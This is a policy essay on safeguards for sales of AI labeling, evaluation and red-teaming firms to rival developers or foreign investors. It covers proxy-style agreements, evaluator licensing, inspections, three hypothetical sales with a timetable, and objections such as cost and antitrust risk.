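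The plan for shared services would have to list AI tools. If a labeling firm checks its work with its new parent's model, each check may send a client's prompts to the parent, even though nobody has asked for a file. The firm should use the parent's models on material from the parent's rivals only where the parent can't read or keep the inputs. It also shouldn't let anyone train a model on that material without the client's consent.

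Rules about buildings matter less for a firm whose labelers work from home. It needs tight limits on each account and a quick way to close accounts.

The buyer will still need some figures for its own books. Companies negotiating mergers often use a "clean team", whose members may see confidential information but stay out of decisions where that information would create a conflict. The same method would let a few of the buyer's accountants see revenue by client while its model developers saw only totals.

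### Inspection

DCSA has too few inspectors for the thousands of facilities it supervises, and GAO found in 2026 that DCSA hadn't developed the analytic tools its field staff need to assess risk. A system for AI suppliers could be far smaller. If 40 suppliers had agreements and two inspectors spent five days at each twice a year, the visits would take 800 working days (40 × 2 × 2 × 5). Four or five full-time inspectors could do this work, though writing reports and following up complaints would take several more.

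Kalkar and colleagues suggest reviewing a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and ones that drew credible complaints. An evaluator with serious failings would get no new assignments while the licensing body reviewed its status. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations in the evaluation field that could gain from the mandatory funding they propose, but these measures are sensible regardless of who pays.

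The buyer should pay for inspections of ownership controls, since its purchase makes them necessary. Britain's financial regulator can similarly require a firm to pay for an outside review of itself. Inspectors should work on the supplier's premises, because an inspectorate that collected copies of sensitive data would become a target for thieves.

### What could replace the clearance

The central gap is the clearance itself, because an AI supplier that breaks an agreement with one client can keep serving the others.

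Client contracts can be in place soonest. They work best when a supplier depends on a few large clients that can switch to other suppliers. However, each client has to act alone, and Scale AI survived its clients' departure by finding customers in other fields.

The Defense Department's proposed ownership rule would cover only suppliers with a part in its larger contracts. A broader procurement clause could require any developer that sells AI to the government to use suppliers with approved ownership controls. But developers may well resist more conditions. HSF Kramer reports that the government has already proposed contract terms giving itself free rein over the AI tools it buys.

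For evaluators, the closest equivalent to a defense contractor's security clearance is a license required by law. If developers must hire licensed evaluators, an evaluator that loses its license loses their business, without anyone having to prove that it leaked data. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "live certification" of AI systems, which would lapse or drop to a lower grade when the facts behind it change. An evaluator's license could work the same way, and a change in ownership could be one of the reasons it lapses or is downgraded.

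Nobody needs a license to label data, and requiring one for every labeling firm would be excessive. The duty could fall on the developer instead. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish and follow a plan that includes the security of unreleased model weights. Congress could extend this requirement to sensitive data held by suppliers, including checks on who owns those suppliers. The bill's penalties for breaking such duties run up to $1 million a day.

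The bill's retention rule would need changing, because it requires licensed evaluators to keep unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years, and a buyer could inherit this archive. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic instead wants evaluators barred from copying or retaining confidential information. Regulators need the records to check an evaluator's work, so a reasonable compromise would be to leave an encrypted copy with an independent custodian who opens it only for regulators.

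Two features of the defense system have no real equivalent for AI suppliers. Their employees don't owe secrecy to the government, though they could sign agreements directly with clients. Theft of trade secrets is a crime, but prosecutors would have to show that the material qualifies as a trade secret, without an official marking to help them.

### Three hypothetical sales

#### A rival developer buys 49 percent of a labeling firm

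Suppose a labeling firm has annual revenue of $600 million. Of that, $150 million comes from a developer that wants to invest in the firm, $360 million from three of that developer's rivals, and the rest from other customers. The developer offers $3 billion for a nonvoting 49 percent stake and hires the founder, who keeps a large block of voting shares.

The sale could go ahead under terms modeled on a proxy agreement. Three approved directors would vote the founder's shares while the founder works for the buyer, along with any votes the buyer later acquires. Neither the buyer nor the founder would have a board seat. The firm would assign a separate team to each developer and give all of them equal access to its best annotators, much as Northrop had to do for rival missile builders.

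To give the sellers a reason to protect the clients, part of the sale price should depend on how the firm handles the rivals' material. Client contracts could require an independent agent to hold back 10 percent of the price, or $300 million, for two years. The sellers would get the money once an inspector confirmed that the firm had deleted or separated the material.

Clients would have to get these terms into their contracts before a bidder appeared. Even with these terms, the founder would remember what the clients had ordered. Their leaving could also make the firm more dependent on the buyer. If all three rival clients left, the firm's annual revenue would fall to $240 million, and the buyer's share of it would rise from 25 to about 63 percent. Clients should therefore get their material back before they stop buying.

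#### A developer buys the evaluator that tests it and its rivals

Suppose a developer wants to buy an evaluator with 40 employees that tests models for it and three competitors. The best arrangement is to forbid the purchase for as long as the evaluator does this work, because an information barrier can't make the staff impartial.

If no law allows that, the evaluator should stop testing for all four developers on the day it signs the deal, much as the SEC's rule would require of an auditor. It would pass unfinished tests to another organization and give its held-out questions to an independent nonprofit so that the buyer couldn't train on them.

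An evaluator's conflict of interest starts before the sale is signed, because managers who hope to sell have a reason to please the likely buyer. Someone outside the evaluator should therefore recheck any report on the buyer or its rivals produced during the sale talks. Older reports can stand with a notice of the sale attached.

The buyer should also promise not to put the evaluator's staff on competing models for a year. This restricts only how the buyer assigns its employees, who remain free to leave, so it is less likely to conflict with California's limits on non-compete agreements. Compliance would be hard to check, though, and the staff would still remember what they had seen. The field would also have one fewer independent evaluator, whatever the terms of the agreement.

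#### An allied fund takes 15 percent of a red-teaming firm

Suppose a Dutch investment fund wants 15 percent of an American red-teaming firm and a seat on its board. The firm holds working attacks on unreleased models. The sale should normally go ahead on terms close to a security control agreement. The fund's director would discuss budgets and strategy but leave the room for any discussion of a client's model. An approved outside director would join the board first. The fund would get no veto over hiring testers or publishing results.

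The firm has to find out who is behind the fund. FDD (2026) criticizes a CFIUS program for trusted investors, arguing that the real danger comes from ownership structures designed to hide a state's influence. If a Chinese state company supplied 20 percent of the fund's money, its indirect share of the firm would be only 3 percent (0.20 × 0.15), below both the 5 percent reporting threshold and the 10 percent that FDD suggested for exporters. But if that company could choose the fund's managers, it would effectively control the fund's whole 15 percent stake and its board seat, and the firm should refuse the investment.

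Export law complicates these agreements. Just Security notes that testing a model for weapons-related abilities can release controlled information to the tester, and that showing such information to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. The rules can also change suddenly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, then lifted the requirement 18 days later. The firm should therefore be able to cut off a foreign director's or employee's access within a day.

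Even with these controls, the fund's director would learn who the clients are and how much they pay. The fund might also own shares in an AI developer or sell its stake to a less acceptable buyer. The agreement should require the fund to disclose its AI holdings and get approval before transferring its board seat.

#### Timetable for each sale

| Stage | Rival and labeling firm | Developer and evaluator | Fund and red-teaming firm |
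|---|---|---|---|
| Talks become serious | Report the bidder; keep client orders from it | Report the bidder; send affected findings for outside review | Report the fund and its backers |
| Signing | Tell clients and freeze new data | Tell clients, stop the tests and cancel access | Tell clients |
| Minimum wait before closing | 60 days, to appoint directors and return or separate data | 90 days, to hand over tests and seal records | 30 days, to appoint the outside director and check the networks |
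| First year | Inspect after 3 and 12 months | Check staff assignments after 6 and 12 months | Inspect after 12 months |
| Later | Release the held-back money after 24 months | Keep the notice on old reports | Review if the fund sells or gains new rights |

Without a licensing body, clients could name an independent law firm in their contracts to receive the first report. The firm could carry out the steps the parties had agreed to, but it couldn't stop a sale.

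### Objections

#### Cost and lost investment

Small suppliers would feel the cost most. In 2025, the Commerce Department introduced a different ownership rule, which applied to exports. Thea Kendler, a former department official, said its success would depend partly on whether small and medium companies could handle the work (Axios, *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*, 2025).

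For an evaluator with 30 employees, the safeguards might cost roughly $380,000 a year: three directors at $60,000 each, a security officer at $150,000 and $50,000 for inspections. That is about 5 percent of a $7.5 million payroll, and many small firms would struggle to pay it. But a firm would face the full cost only if a sensitive investor appeared, and that investor could pay it. Other firms would just file a short ownership statement. Kalkar and colleagues also want lighter duties for small evaluators, such as written procedures and conflict declarations instead of a compliance department.

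The rules would probably deter some investors, and some suppliers would sell for less. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could scale back its efforts against foreign influence to let more companies into defense contracting. It also describes a Defense Department program that connects companies with investors the department has vetted. A similar program could help AI suppliers replace lost investment. Exempting passive stakes would keep much of the investment available.

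#### Staff and know-how

Some buyers mainly want a supplier's people and what they know. They could avoid a rule on share purchases by hiring the team, as Anthropic did with Humanloop.

This objection is largely correct. Agreements protect files, future access and the supplier's independence much better than they protect what testers remember. Clients can reduce the damage by limiting how much any one tester learns and by treating the departure of a whole team as a reportable event. They should also assume that a determined buyer will learn some of what the team knows, and fix known weaknesses before the team members start their new jobs.

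#### Antitrust risk in joint terms

Ownership terms would work better if all large developers used them. But if competitors agree not to buy from a supplier that sells to a particular rival, they may be organizing an illegal boycott. The legal risk is greatest when a few developers meet privately and choose which buyers to exclude.

A standards body could consult suppliers and investors, then publish model contract terms on notice, deletion and inspection. Each developer would decide for itself whether to use them and when to end a contract. This lowers the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it, so the body should get legal advice and keep developers from discussing particular deals.

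#### False assurance

A certificate could make matters worse if developers trusted it and handed over more material. Kalkar and colleagues recount how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that couldn't get the top credit rating from one agency went to another, while investors relied on the resulting ratings. An owner might likewise look for a lenient inspector.

The licensing body should choose the inspector, and the certificate should list what the inspector tested, such as whether the parent company's staff could open a rival's folder. The certificate should also state that nobody can verify what employees say in private. Developers should keep sending suppliers as little data as they can, even when a supplier is certified.

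### Barring some purchases, or adding no new rule

A ban is easier to enforce than an agreement because nobody has to monitor the owner for years. The case for a ban is strongest when a developer wants control of an evaluator that tests its models or its rivals' models. A ban also makes sense when an adversary state wants control of any supplier that holds model weights or details of attacks that still work, because fines and lost contracts are unlikely to deter the state from breaking an agreement.

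A ban on developers buying evaluators would make it harder for evaluators to raise money, and it might force a failing one to close when a developer could have saved it. An exception could let a developer buy a failing evaluator after it has stopped testing and returned its clients' material. A general ban on developers buying labeling firms seems excessive, because the main danger there is a leak, and agreements can at least reduce that danger.

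One argument against adding a rule is that no buyer is publicly known to have misused a client's material, and large clients can leave or write better contracts. Industry groups also think licensing is coming too early. BSA, which represents software companies, opposed California's bill, arguing that auditing methods are still developing and that a state system could favor particular ones too soon. BSA's members would benefit from lighter regulation, but the concern is reasonable.

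The argument for leaving protection to private contracts is more convincing for labeling firms than for evaluators. A developer that loses its grading rubrics bears most of the loss, so it has good reason to negotiate protection and can decide how much to pay for it. The public also relies on an evaluator's findings but has no contract with the evaluator, and the developer that pays for the test may be happy with a lenient owner. The state could require an evaluator to disclose its owners, and bar it from testing for a developer that controls it or competes with its owner, without choosing a testing method.
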